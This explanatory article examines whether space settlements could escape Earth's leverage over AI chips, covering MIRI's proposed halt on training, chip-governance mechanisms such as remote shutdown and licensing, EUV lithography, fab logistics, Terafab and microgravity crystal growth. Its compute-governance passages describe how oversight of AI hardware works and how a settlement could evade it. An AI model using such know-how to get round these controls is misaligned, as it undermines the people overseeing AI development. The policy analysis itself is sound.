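# Off-world industrial self-sufficiency and Earth's leverage over AI compute

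## What hold does Earth have over AI computing in space?

Off-world industrial self-sufficiency is the ability of a settlement in orbit, on the Moon or on Mars to make what it needs without shipments from Earth. No settlement has this ability. Astronauts have lived in orbit continuously since 2000, but they depend on supplies delivered by cargo ships. For AI, the most important shipments are chips, because the most capable systems run on specialised chips that only factories on Earth can make. The governments that host those factories can forbid a sale. Supply leverage is the power to influence someone by withholding chips, chipmaking tools, materials or spare parts. Earth would have no supply leverage over a settlement that needed none of these from Earth.

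### Why AI needs so many chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as a GPU or Google's TPU. A modern AI model consists largely of enormous tables of numbers, and training or using it mostly means multiplying those tables together. An accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor, and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory chips) beside it supplies the data quickly.

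Engineers measure training runs in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ of them per second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would take about 79 years to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would take a month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is not large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month would take 100,000 H100s.

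Frontier compute means the quantity and quality of hardware needed to train or run models near the best of their time. That threshold also keeps rising, so it can't be defined as a fixed number of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years, or roughly 4.5 times a year.

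Running a trained model (inference) takes far less hardware than training one. A trained model is a file, so a settlement could receive it by radio or by ship. The settlement would still need accelerators to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once.

Very few firms can supply this hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading accelerators, and three companies supply nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A few governments can therefore cut off almost any buyer. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022.

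### The acute risk period

States use supply leverage against rivals for ordinary strategic reasons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, want to use it to restrain AI development everywhere, including in their own countries. They argue that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well cause human extinction if anyone builds it before researchers know how to make it safe. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.) The coalition would also withhold chips and chipmaking inputs from countries that did not join.

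Hardware is an appealing point of control because it is hard to hide. Frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and inspectors can count chips, unlike ideas. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their "Compute Pause Button" on the same reasoning, with controls on chip manufacture, distribution and customer access.

The acute risk period is the time when advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something comparably irreversible) and nobody can reliably prevent it. MIRI popularised the term. In a strategy outline that accompanied its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period to work out what such a future looks like, because irreversible decisions made while a catastrophe might arrive at any moment would probably go very badly. The acute risk period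 therefore has to end first. MIRI then expected a new technology, developed with the help of a limited and well-aligned AI, to end it. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the outline described what the world probably needs to do, not MIRI's own plan of work.

MIRI's emphasis has since moved to governments. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* raises the possibility of a megaproject "squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period" and lists an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI as one of the institute's objectives. Whether such a halt would end the acute risk period, or only limit the danger while the halt lasts, depends partly on how the term is defined. Either way, the halt has to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch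 up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

A halt on AI would also have to cover any settlement with its own supply of frontier compute, which would be difficult. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that if groups rush to settle space independently, humanity-wide agreements will become far harder to reach. Its examples are a ban on a powerful weapons technology and a pause for reflection before some irreversible step. A halt on AI would be harder to agree for the same reason.

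This is a remote worry compared with an uncooperative country on Earth, and how serious it is depends heavily on how long the halt has to last. No off-world settlement will affect a five-year pause, but Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last decades, which makes the worry harder to dismiss.

Keeping settlements dependent on Earth also has a drawback. 80,000 Hours calls the point at which a settlement becomes self-sustaining critical, because from roughly then on it could help humanity recover from a catastrophe on Earth. However, a settlement might be able to survive the loss of Earth's industry without being able to make frontier chips. It would need to produce food, air, medicine and machinery, and some electronics to run them, but not the most advanced accelerators.

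### Hold, maintain, reproduce

A settlement escapes Earth's supply leverage in three stages, each of which ends a different form of that leverage. It must first have enough chips, then keep them running, and then make more.

Earth can withhold AI accelerators from a settlement until it has enough for its purposes. A few dozen can run a large model, but training one near the frontier takes thousands at the very least. Governments can block both the sale of accelerators and their launch. According to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the research organisation Forethought, SpaceX's Starship is the only vehicle on track to launch computing hardware cheaply and often enough to matter in the next few years. That makes launch a chokepoint too, although SpaceX also runs a frontier AI laboratory and so has its own interests in whose hardware it launches. Refusing further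 sales does not affect accelerators the settlement already has.

Earth might keep some control over chips even after delivering them. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that could shut down remotely or automatically above a set scale, and licensing schemes under which a chip would stop working unless its owner kept renewing permission. These controls work only if the owner cannot bypass them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such mechanisms, finds them feasible in principle, though some are more mature than others.

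Chips also fail, and so do the pumps, power converters and memory around them. For satellites that nobody can repair, Forethought assumes that dead chips, radiation damage and mechanical faults remove about 9 percent of computing capacity a year, which would halve it in a little over seven years. A settlement with technicians or capable robots should lose capacity more slowly, because it can swap boards and strip dead machines for parts. But until the settlement can make its own spare parts, Earth has leverage because it can withhold them. A large stockpile would only delay the effect.

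Earth's remaining leverage is its power to withhold chipmaking tools and materials, which ends only when the settlement can reproduce its accelerators. Owning a fab is not enough, because a settlement that imported a complete fab would still depend on Earth if it had to import purified chemicals and replacement parts. To end that dependence, it would need to make every material it could not stockpile from local soil, ice or air, and have some way to rebuild its tools as they wore out.

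A settlement can therefore end its dependence on Earth either by importing enough chips and spares to last as long as it needs them or by learning to make its own. Importing a stockpile is easier, but rough arithmetic shows that whether it is enough depends on what the settlement is trying to do.

Suppose a settlement receives a single large shipment of accelerators and loses 9 percent of them a year. After five years it has 62 percent of its original computing power. If the frontier on Earth has kept growing by a factor of 4.5 each year, the settlement's computing power relative to that frontier is less than a thousandth of what it was at the start. The settlement can't remain competitive unless it can make chips.

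Earth's hold can weaken over time, however, if the concern is a fixed level of dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. If the settlement had access to those algorithms, its shrunken stock of chips could after five years do what would have taken about 150 times its original computing power at the start. A halt on Earth makes this worse in one respect, because an old stockpile no longer falls further behind the frontier. One reason to restrict research on algorithms as well as hardware, as Scher and colleagues propose, is that if algorithms kept improving during a halt, a settlement could become dangerous on imported chips alone, without ever needing a fab.

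The calculation extrapolates from past trends and one modelled failure rate, so the exact factors are unreliable. But the gap between the two cases is so wide that it would remain even if those factors were far off.

Scher and colleagues think that if the world dismantled its existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure for making them. Building a chip industry off-world would probably take longer, because a country on Earth would still have roads, universities, a chemical industry and breathable air.

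### Orbit, the Moon and Mars

How tightly supply leverage grips depends on where the settlement is.

| | Low Earth orbit | Moon | Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip from Earth | Hours to a few days | About three days by a fast route | Usually six to nine months |
| Resupply | Whenever a rocket is ready | Launch opportunities every month | Launch windows about every 26 months |
| Gravity (Earth = 1) | Near-weightlessness | 0.17 | 0.38 |
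| Materials on site | None | Soil rich in oxygen, silicon, iron and aluminium; ice near the poles; very little carbon or nitrogen | Carbon dioxide air with a little nitrogen and argon; water ice; soil of silicates, iron oxides and salts |

Earth circles the Sun in 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth laps Mars about every 780 days, or 26 months. Only around then is the trip short enough to be practical with ordinary rockets. If a part breaks on Mars just after the last ship of a launch window has left Earth, its replacement leaves about 26 months later and takes another six to nine months to arrive, a total wait of nearly three years.

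That delay both strengthens and weakens Earth's hold. A Martian data centre would depend on Earth for almost everything at first; 80,000 Hours expects an early base to need a continual supply of resources, parts, fuel and people, on a planet with an atmosphere about 1 percent as dense as Earth's, some fifty times the radiation and toxic soil. But a prudent operator would have to keep about three years of spares on hand just to cope with the normal delivery schedule. An embargo would start to hurt only when those spares ran low, and the dispute that caused it might be over by then. A lunar base could manage with much smaller stocks, and its operators would notice a missed delivery within weeks or months.

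Orbit is the easiest place to reach, but independence from Earth is hardest there because it offers sunlight but no raw materials. For now, every kilogram of a factory and its raw material has to come from Earth, though in principle the Moon or an asteroid could supply some of it. Weightlessness also alters basic industrial processes, because liquids do not settle and bubbles do not rise. On the Moon and Mars, liquids settle and bubbles rise, but more slowly than on Earth.

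### What is computing off Earth today

A small amount of AI hardware is already in orbit. Hewlett Packard Enterprise installed its Spaceborne Computer-2 on the International Space Station in 2021 and showed that off-the-shelf equipment could survive there with protective software, according to the 2026 paper *Glass Box at Orbit*. The start-up Starcloud demonstrated computing in orbit in 2025, according to Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*. Forethought reports that by May 2026, China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites and had run Alibaba's language model Qwen3.

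Companies are planning much larger deployments. SpaceX applied to American regulators in early 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites. On 1 December NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital version of its Vera Rubin computing system that it is designing with SpaceX. Each system will hold 72 GPUs, and the first launch is due in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). Each GPU is faster than an H100, so a single system would far exceed the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility, but it would fall well short of what a frontier training run needs. Forethought expects limited bandwidth between satellites to confine orbital data centres to inference at first, and doubts that they will provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030 unless AI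 transforms the economy sooner.

The Moon and Mars have no data centres of this kind. The computers there are mostly the ones that spacecraft carried to steer, run instruments and send back results.

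## What does it take to make a frontier AI chip?

A settlement that wanted to reproduce its accelerators would have to repeat a process now spread across at least half a dozen countries. The H100, for example, is built around an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon, about the size of a postage stamp, that holds 80 billion transistors (tiny electrical switches). TSMC makes that piece in Taiwan in a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Engineers call a generation of chipmaking technology a node, and nodes with smaller numbers usually produce denser and more efficient chips. The H100 uses a node from TSMC's 5-nanometre family, which is no longer the newest.

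### From quartz to wafer

The raw material is quartz, which is silicon dioxide. An electric arc furnace heats it with carbon to around 2,000°C. The carbon removes the oxygen, leaving silicon that is about 99 percent pure. This is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips, because even a few impurity atoms per million change how silicon conducts electricity.

Manufacturers usually purify silicon by reacting it with hydrogen chloride to form trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at about 32°C, and distilling it repeatedly to remove the impurities. The vapour, mixed with hydrogen, then flows over silicon rods heated to about 1,100°C, where it breaks down and deposits silicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Wacker in Germany, Hemlock in the United States and Tokuyama in Japan supply most silicon of this grade.

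The rods consist of many small crystals, but a wafer has to be a single crystal. A furnace melts the silicon under argon in a quartz crucible. A machine then dips a seed crystal into the melt and draws it slowly upwards while turning it, and silicon freezes onto the seed in the same atomic arrangement. After a few days, this produces a cylinder 300 millimetres across that weighs several hundred kilograms. The crucible slowly dissolves during the process and cracks as it cools, so the plant needs a steady supply of new ones. Much of the quartz pure enough to line them comes from mines around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The mines closed for a time in 2024 after Hurricane Helene.

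Diamond wire cuts the cylinder into wafers, and grinding, etching and polishing make them flat. A finished wafer is about three quarters of a millimetre thick and weighs 128 grams. Five companies make most of the world's supply: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, Siltronic in Germany and SK Siltron in South Korea.

### A thousand steps

A fab builds the chip on the wafer in layers, repeating the same cycle dozens of times. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal. Another machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes part of it away to leave a stencil. Plasma then etches the film where the stencil leaves it exposed. To change how parts of the silicon conduct, an implanter fires boron, phosphorus or arsenic into them, a step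 called doping. Cleaning removes the resist and debris, polishing levels the surface, and the next layer begins.

| Step | Consumables | Main toolmakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deposition | Silane, tungsten hexafluoride, pure metals | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Coating and developing | Photoresist, developer, solvents | Tokyo Electron, with most of the market |
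| Lithography | Masks, tin, hydrogen | ASML alone for EUV; ASML, Nikon and Canon for older types |
| Etching | Gases containing fluorine, chlorine or bromine; chamber linings | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Doping | Compounds of boron, phosphorus and arsenic | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) |
| Cleaning and polishing | Ultrapure water, acids, hydrogen peroxide, abrasive slurry, pads | SCREEN and Ebara (Japan), Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
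| Inspection | Few | KLA (US), with most of the market |

Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps and about three months. The number of steps matters as much as their difficulty because small losses compound. If each of a thousand steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only 37 percent of the chips would survive (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Fabs keep losses low by constantly measuring wafers and adjusting the tools, a skill that takes engineers years to learn. Without those engineers, even a complete set of machines would mostly produce scrap.

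### How an EUV machine works

Lithography decides how small the parts of a chip can be. Half the distance between the closest lines a machine can print is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* is about 0.3 in a well-run process. The best older machines use ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres with an aperture of 1.35, so they reach about 43 nanometres. (Chipmakers can go finer by printing one layer in several passes, at a cost in time and errors.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and with an aperture of 0.33 it reaches about 12. The newest "High-NA" machines raise the aperture to 0.55. Intel, which assembled the first commercial one in Oregon in 2024, expects features up to 1.7 times smaller from it, which is simply the ratio of the two apertures.

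Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine has to work in a near-vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It also has to make the light itself. According to ASML, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, an online textbook, gives their size as about 20 micrometres across and their rate as 50,000 a second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser, described in TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*, then heats the disc to several hundred thousand degrees. This turns the tin into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons, which gives off EUV light. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML is now moving to 100,000 droplets a second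 with three pulses each.

The machine uses little tin. At 50,000 droplets a second of that size, it gets through about 130 grams a day, or less than 50 kilograms a year, and a settlement could easily store decades' worth. The mirror that collects the light is a much bigger problem because it sits right beside the plasma, where tin lands on it and dulls it. The machine feeds in hydrogen, which, as *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z* explains, turns the tin into a gas that pumps can remove. This works far better than it used to, but not perfectly. Light sources now run for well over a year before someone has to swap the mirror for a clean one, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

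Light from the collector reflects off a series of mirrors to the mask, which is also a mirror and carries the pattern at four times its final size. More mirrors then direct the light to the wafer. The mask and wafer move in step while a narrow strip of light scans the pattern onto the wafer. The mirrors have alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and their surfaces have to be accurate to a few picometres, less than the width of an atom. According to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024), each mirror still absorbs more than 30 percent of the light, and a standard machine has four mirrors before the mask and six after it.

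Those losses compound. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) describes a source that uses a laser of more than 20,000 watts to send 250 watts of EUV light into the scanner. Of that, 50 watts reach the mask. If the mask and six more mirrors each reflect 70 percent, about 4 watts reach the wafer. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the energy use of its current standard model as 5.5 kilowatt-hours for each pass of a wafer. At the rated speed of 230 wafers an hour, the whole machine draws about 1.3 megawatts.

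The light then lands on the resist. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from the older machines, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. Random variation in where they land leaves the edges of the pattern rough. Newer resists contain tin or hafnium, which absorb more of the photons. Japanese companies make most of the world's EUV resist, and two other Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make the blank plates for the masks.

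A High-NA machine weighs 165 tons. Intel's came in more than 250 crates, packed in 43 freight containers and carried by several cargo planes and 20 trucks. The machine costs up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Even a standard EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. ASML as a whole has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, according to its *Strategic report*.

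Some of those suppliers have no substitute. The German company Zeiss is the only source of the optics, and ASML had lent it €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, much of it to expand production, according to Longform.social's commentary on ASML's annual report. The same commentary says ASML considers second sources for such parts uneconomic. If ASML, with €32.7 billion in annual sales, can't justify a second supplier of optics, a settlement with a few machines would struggle to justify its own.

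Chipmakers also depend on ASML long after it delivers the machines. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales, from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *ASML Holding N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. That figure overstates what fabs must spend to keep these machines running, because it also covers older types of machine and optional upgrades. Even so, off-world customers would need a source for the many parts and hours of engineers' time that maintenance requires.

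### From wafer to server

About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on a wafer. Test machines, nearly all from Advantest in Japan or Teradyne in the United States, touch each chip with fine probes to check whether it works. Nvidia leaves some of the H100's processing units switched off, so it can still sell a chip with a few flaws. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips.

An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is made separately from its processor. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make ordinary memory chips in their own fabs with their own processes. They then thin the chips, stack eight or more of them, and connect the layers with thousands of copper wires that run vertically through the silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, the investment research firm Bernstein estimated that producing one terawatt of AI hardware a year, measured by the electricity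 the hardware would draw, would require 22.4 million wafers of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra processors and 15.8 million wafers of high-bandwidth memory. At that ratio, a settlement would need about seven wafers of memory for every ten wafers of processors.

In the packaging stage, TSMC mounts the processor and its memory stacks side by side on another piece of silicon that holds only wiring, then attaches that piece to a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board. Packaging lines cannot run without the substrate's insulating film, almost all of which comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

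The finished module goes onto a board with power converters and capacitors, and the board goes into a server with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Nvidia's own H100 server holds eight accelerators, weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Most of the other parts are easier to make than the accelerator, but the server needs thousands of them to run, and they come from hundreds of firms.

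### What a fab needs

A standard leading-edge fab costs about $25 billion, according to TechSoda, a chip industry newsletter. Experienced companies need three to five years to build one. A finished fab employs a few thousand people, many of them engineers who have spent their careers on one type of manufacturing step.

A large fab draws between 100 and 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. It rinses wafers with tens of thousands of tonnes of ultrapure water a day, though a good fab recycles most of it. The water must contain almost nothing else, because a speck of dust or a trace of metal can ruin a transistor. The fab also uses tens of thousands of cubic metres of nitrogen an hour to keep air and moisture away from the wafers. On Earth, a plant beside the fab separates nitrogen from the air. A lunar fab would have to import it and lose very little.

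A fab also needs sulphuric and hydrofluoric acid, ammonia, hydrogen peroxide, solvents, and dozens of specialised gases, some of which catch fire on contact with air. These chemicals must be far purer than those used in ordinary industry, and each usually comes from a few plants whose operators have spent years proving to chipmakers that their product is pure enough.

### How much would it weigh?

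Nobody publishes the mass of a complete fab, but a rough estimate is possible for one that processes 100,000 wafers a month. Such a fab typically has about 20 EUV machines, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Factory to Rule Them All* (2026). The source is an investors' site, but its figure looks about right. A machine that handles 230 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time makes about 134,000 passes a month, so 20 machines could give each wafer 27 passes. The most advanced chips need 20 or more.

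The other masses below are assumptions, apart from that of the EUV machines.

| Equipment | Assumption | Mass in tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines | 20, at 165 tonnes each | 3,300 |
| Other chipmaking tools | 1,500, at 8 tonnes each | 12,000 |
| Pumps, chillers, pipes, water and gas plants, clean-room equipment | As much as all the tools together | 15,300 |
| Total | | About 31,000 |

SpaceX designs Starship to carry at least 100 tonnes, so this would take around 300 landings, and each ship bound for the Moon or Mars also needs several tanker flights to refuel it in orbit. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of two either way, and it leaves out the building and the power supply. On Earth the building takes several hundred thousand tonnes of concrete and steel, so a settlement would have to make most of that from local material or find a lighter design. For power, NASA has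 allowed six tonnes for a 40-kilowatt lunar reactor. At that rate 150 megawatts would add another 22,500 tonnes, though a bigger reactor should weigh less per kilowatt.

At an assumed 20 kilograms of chemicals per wafer, the fab would use 24,000 tonnes a year, more than the mass of all the chipmaking tools in the table combined. The wafers themselves would add only about 150 tonnes. A fab of this size off Earth makes no sense unless local industry supplies or recycles nearly all its chemicals.

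But a settlement wouldn't need a fab of this size. If half of the 60 H100-sized chips on each wafer worked, 100,000 wafers a month would yield three million chips. To make 100,000 chips in a year, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month, a settlement would need only about 280 wafers a month. The equipment wouldn't shrink in proportion, because the line would still need at least one of every kind of tool. With two EUV machines, 300 other tools and the same allowance for supporting plant, the smaller fab would weigh about 5,500 tonnes. Cutting output by a factor of 360 would therefore cut mass by a factor of less than six.

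That is still only 55 landings. The fab would also need less chemical supply, about 70 tonnes a year, or somewhat more because small lines are wasteful. A settlement could store several years' supply of most of these chemicals, but photoresist usually spoils within about a year. A memory line and a packaging line would add a few thousand tonnes. For comparison, 100,000 finished H100s in Nvidia's servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes. So weight alone would not prevent a settlement with cheap heavy transport from owning a small frontier fab.

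A more serious problem is that the estimate counts the tools but none of the industries that make and repair them. The small line would contain millions of parts that wear out, including pump bearings, laser components, seals, valves and the collector mirror. To replace that mirror, a settlement would need machines that can polish and coat a surface to within picometres, instruments that can measure the result, and the firms that make those machines and instruments. Many of the tools also run on advanced chips, so the line would depend partly on its own output. We can't sensibly estimate the mass of all this, because most of what ASML and Zeiss contribute is knowledge held by tens of thousands of people. A settlement might settle for a simpler fab that makes older kinds of chip, but those chips would not be frontier compute by today's standard.

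The small line would also be a very expensive way to make chips on Earth, where fabs are large because their tools cost so much that they have to run day and night. A settlement that wanted independence badly enough might accept the expense.

### Terafab

Terafab, a large project on Earth, is an attempt to bring more of the chain under a single owner. It is a joint venture of SpaceX and Tesla, both run by Elon Musk, and is intended partly to make chips for data centres in orbit. Musk complains that TSMC, Samsung and Micron are not willing to expand as fast as his companies would like. "We need the chips, so we're going to build the Terafab," he said, according to Manufacturing Dive.

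Terafab's site is in Grimes County, Texas. The first phase will cost more than $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), and the plant will eventually cover 100 million square feet. That is about five times the floor space of the world's largest building, based on figures in Fortune (2026). Musk had spoken earlier in the year of a $119 billion plant, according to IMPO's *SpaceX Picks Texas Home for Massive, Multi-Billion-Dollar Terafab*. Logic chips (the processors), memory and packaging normally come from separate factories, often in different countries. Terafab is supposed to handle all three in one place, along with mask-making and testing, so that engineers can try and correct new designs much faster.

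Terafab has told equipment makers that it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*. The memory share alone would rival Samsung's entire estimated capacity for that kind of chip. But the total, 12 million wafers a year, is well short of what the project needs to meet its goal of more than a terawatt of computing hardware a year. Bernstein's estimates for one terawatt, including ordinary processors, add up to about 41 million wafers a year, and it put the number of fabs at between 142 and 358. Musk's engineers might need fewer wafers with their own designs, but those designs would have to use less than a third as many wafers per terawatt as Nvidia's.

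The schedule is also ambitious. Tesla broke ground on a smaller research fab near Austin in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports that Musk hopes for volume production at the main site in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, though he said the schedule has "big error bars". Volume production would then begin little more than two years after the companies announced the site. The first EUV machine has already slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027 because the test line won't be ready for it, according to *马斯克豪掷400亿美元欲买100台光刻机！阿斯麦却不敢把订单算进去* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

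The same article reports that Terafab has told ASML it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030. That fits the plan, because at 20 machines for every 100,000 wafers a month, the logic chips would take about 60, and the other 40 could be enough for memory, which needs EUV for far fewer layers. The article values the order at $40 billion, more than twice the announced cost of the first phase. That assumes $400 million a machine, the price of the High-NA type, so the order could cost much less if Terafab bought mostly standard machines.

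ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in total in 2025, and Terafab is asking for about twice that many. ASML is looking into producing more than 110 in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. But other chipmakers want machines too, and Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reports that demand will probably exceed what ASML can supply in both 2027 and 2028. 凤凰网 reports that ASML has left most of Terafab's possible order out of its own forecasts because it considers the plan too aggressive. ASML is still willing to sell to Terafab, and Musk has said that ASML and other toolmakers hurried their deliveries for the project. But ASML can't build machines faster than Zeiss and thousands of other firms can supply the parts.

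Terafab needs other suppliers besides ASML. Its first stage will probably use Intel's 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, so the manufacturing process would also come from outside. Terafab's buyers have asked Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. In South Korea, they have approached companies in nearly every part of the supply chain, from piping and process materials to components for testing, according to Tsai (2026) in *Elon Musk expands South Korean supplier network for Terafab*. In May, it was still unclear where Terafab would get its memory technology. TechInsights (2026) listed the options as a partnership with Samsung, SK hynix or Micron, or development from scratch.

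So a buyer with tens of billions of dollars, a supportive government and willing suppliers is bringing only the steps that come after toolmaking into one facility. If it succeeds, its owners will no longer depend on TSMC to make their chips, but they will depend more on toolmakers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, because they will own the machines that need servicing.

Terafab is weaker evidence on whether one organisation could also make the tools, because its owners have had little reason to try. Musk has promoted free-electron lasers, which produce light by sending fast electrons past a row of magnets, as an alternative source of EUV, but Terafab will use conventional EUV machines for now, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*. An embargo would give a company or a settlement a much stronger motive than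 Terafab has to replace its toolmakers, but it would also remove the outside help that Terafab relies on. Tesla is already in talks to have Intel make its next AI chip if Terafab runs late, a fallback that an embargoed settlement would not have.

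## What has been manufactured in orbit so far?

Nobody has made a chip in orbit. Since 1973, space agencies and companies have grown small semiconductor crystals and some thin films there, and engineers on Earth have turned a few of the crystals into working devices. The aim has nearly always been to give manufacturers on Earth a better material than they can make themselves. The work has not been aimed at independence from Earth. The furnaces and ingredients have all come from Earth, and the customers have all been there.

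### Why crystals grow differently in orbit

To grow a crystal from a melt, a furnace keeps one end of the liquid hotter than the other and lets it freeze slowly from the cold end. On Earth, hot liquid becomes less dense and rises, while cooler liquid sinks. This flow, called convection, stirs the melt while the crystal grows.

Earth's gravity is still strong at the height of the International Space Station, but everything aboard is falling together, so hot liquid has almost no tendency to rise through cold. Air drag and other small forces leave an effective gravity of roughly a millionth of that on the ground, hence the word "microgravity". The Rayleigh number estimates what this does to convection:

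Ra = *g* × β × Δ*T* × *L*³ ÷ (ν × α)

Here *g* is the effective gravity, β is how much the liquid expands per degree, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *L* is the depth of the liquid. The two quantities in the denominator resist the flow. ν is the liquid's viscosity divided by its density, and α is how fast heat spreads through it. In a layer heated from below, convection starts when Ra passes about 1,700. Below that value, the liquid stays still and heat moves through it by conduction.

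For molten silicon 2 centimetres deep, with a temperature difference of 20°C, the formula gives roughly these values:

| Place | Effective gravity (Earth = 1) | Rayleigh number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 1 | 31,000 |
| Mars | 0.38 | 12,000 |
| Moon | 0.17 | 5,000 |
| Low Earth orbit | 0.000001 | 0.03 |

Orbit stops this kind of convection, but the Moon and Mars only weaken it. Because *L* is cubed, halving the depth of the melt on Earth would cut the Rayleigh number by a factor of eight, which is more than moving the furnace to the Moon would.

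Convection matters because it leaves dopants, the atoms that chipmakers add to change how a semiconductor conducts, unevenly distributed in the crystal. Most dopants fit better in the liquid than in the solid. Suppose the crystal takes up a dopant at half the concentration of the liquid next to it. If convection keeps the melt well mixed, the first part of the crystal has half the intended concentration, and the rejected dopant builds up in the remaining liquid. By the time 90 percent of the melt has frozen, the new solid has about 1.6 times the intended concentration. Irregular stirring also leaves fine bands of higher and lower concentration.

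In a still melt, dopant can leave the freezing surface only by diffusion, the slow, random movement of atoms, so it builds up there until the nearby liquid holds twice the intended concentration. From then on, the crystal takes up half that concentration, which is the intended amount, and stays uniform until freezing is nearly complete.

A melt can still flow in orbit. In a real furnace, some heat always comes from the side, which causes a little flow however small the Rayleigh number. Dopants spread through molten silicon more than a thousand times as slowly as heat does, so a flow too slow to affect the temperature can still disturb them. Surface tension varies with temperature, so it can also drag liquid along any exposed surface, with or without gravity. Growers on Earth can reduce convection more cheaply with a strong magnet, which slows the flow because molten silicon conducts electricity.

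### Vapour and vacuum

Chipmakers can also grow a crystalline film on an existing crystal, a process called epitaxy. In one version, hot gases flow over the crystal and deposit atoms that continue its pattern. In *Beyond Moore's Law, chipmakers look to space* (Electronics360, 2026), Joshua Western, chief executive of the British company Space Forge, says that convection inside the reactor makes this growth uneven on Earth. Microgravity would remove that problem. However, the Rayleigh number, which measures a gas's tendency to convect, falls with the square of the pressure, so running a reactor on Earth at a tenth of normal air pressure already reduces it a hundredfold.

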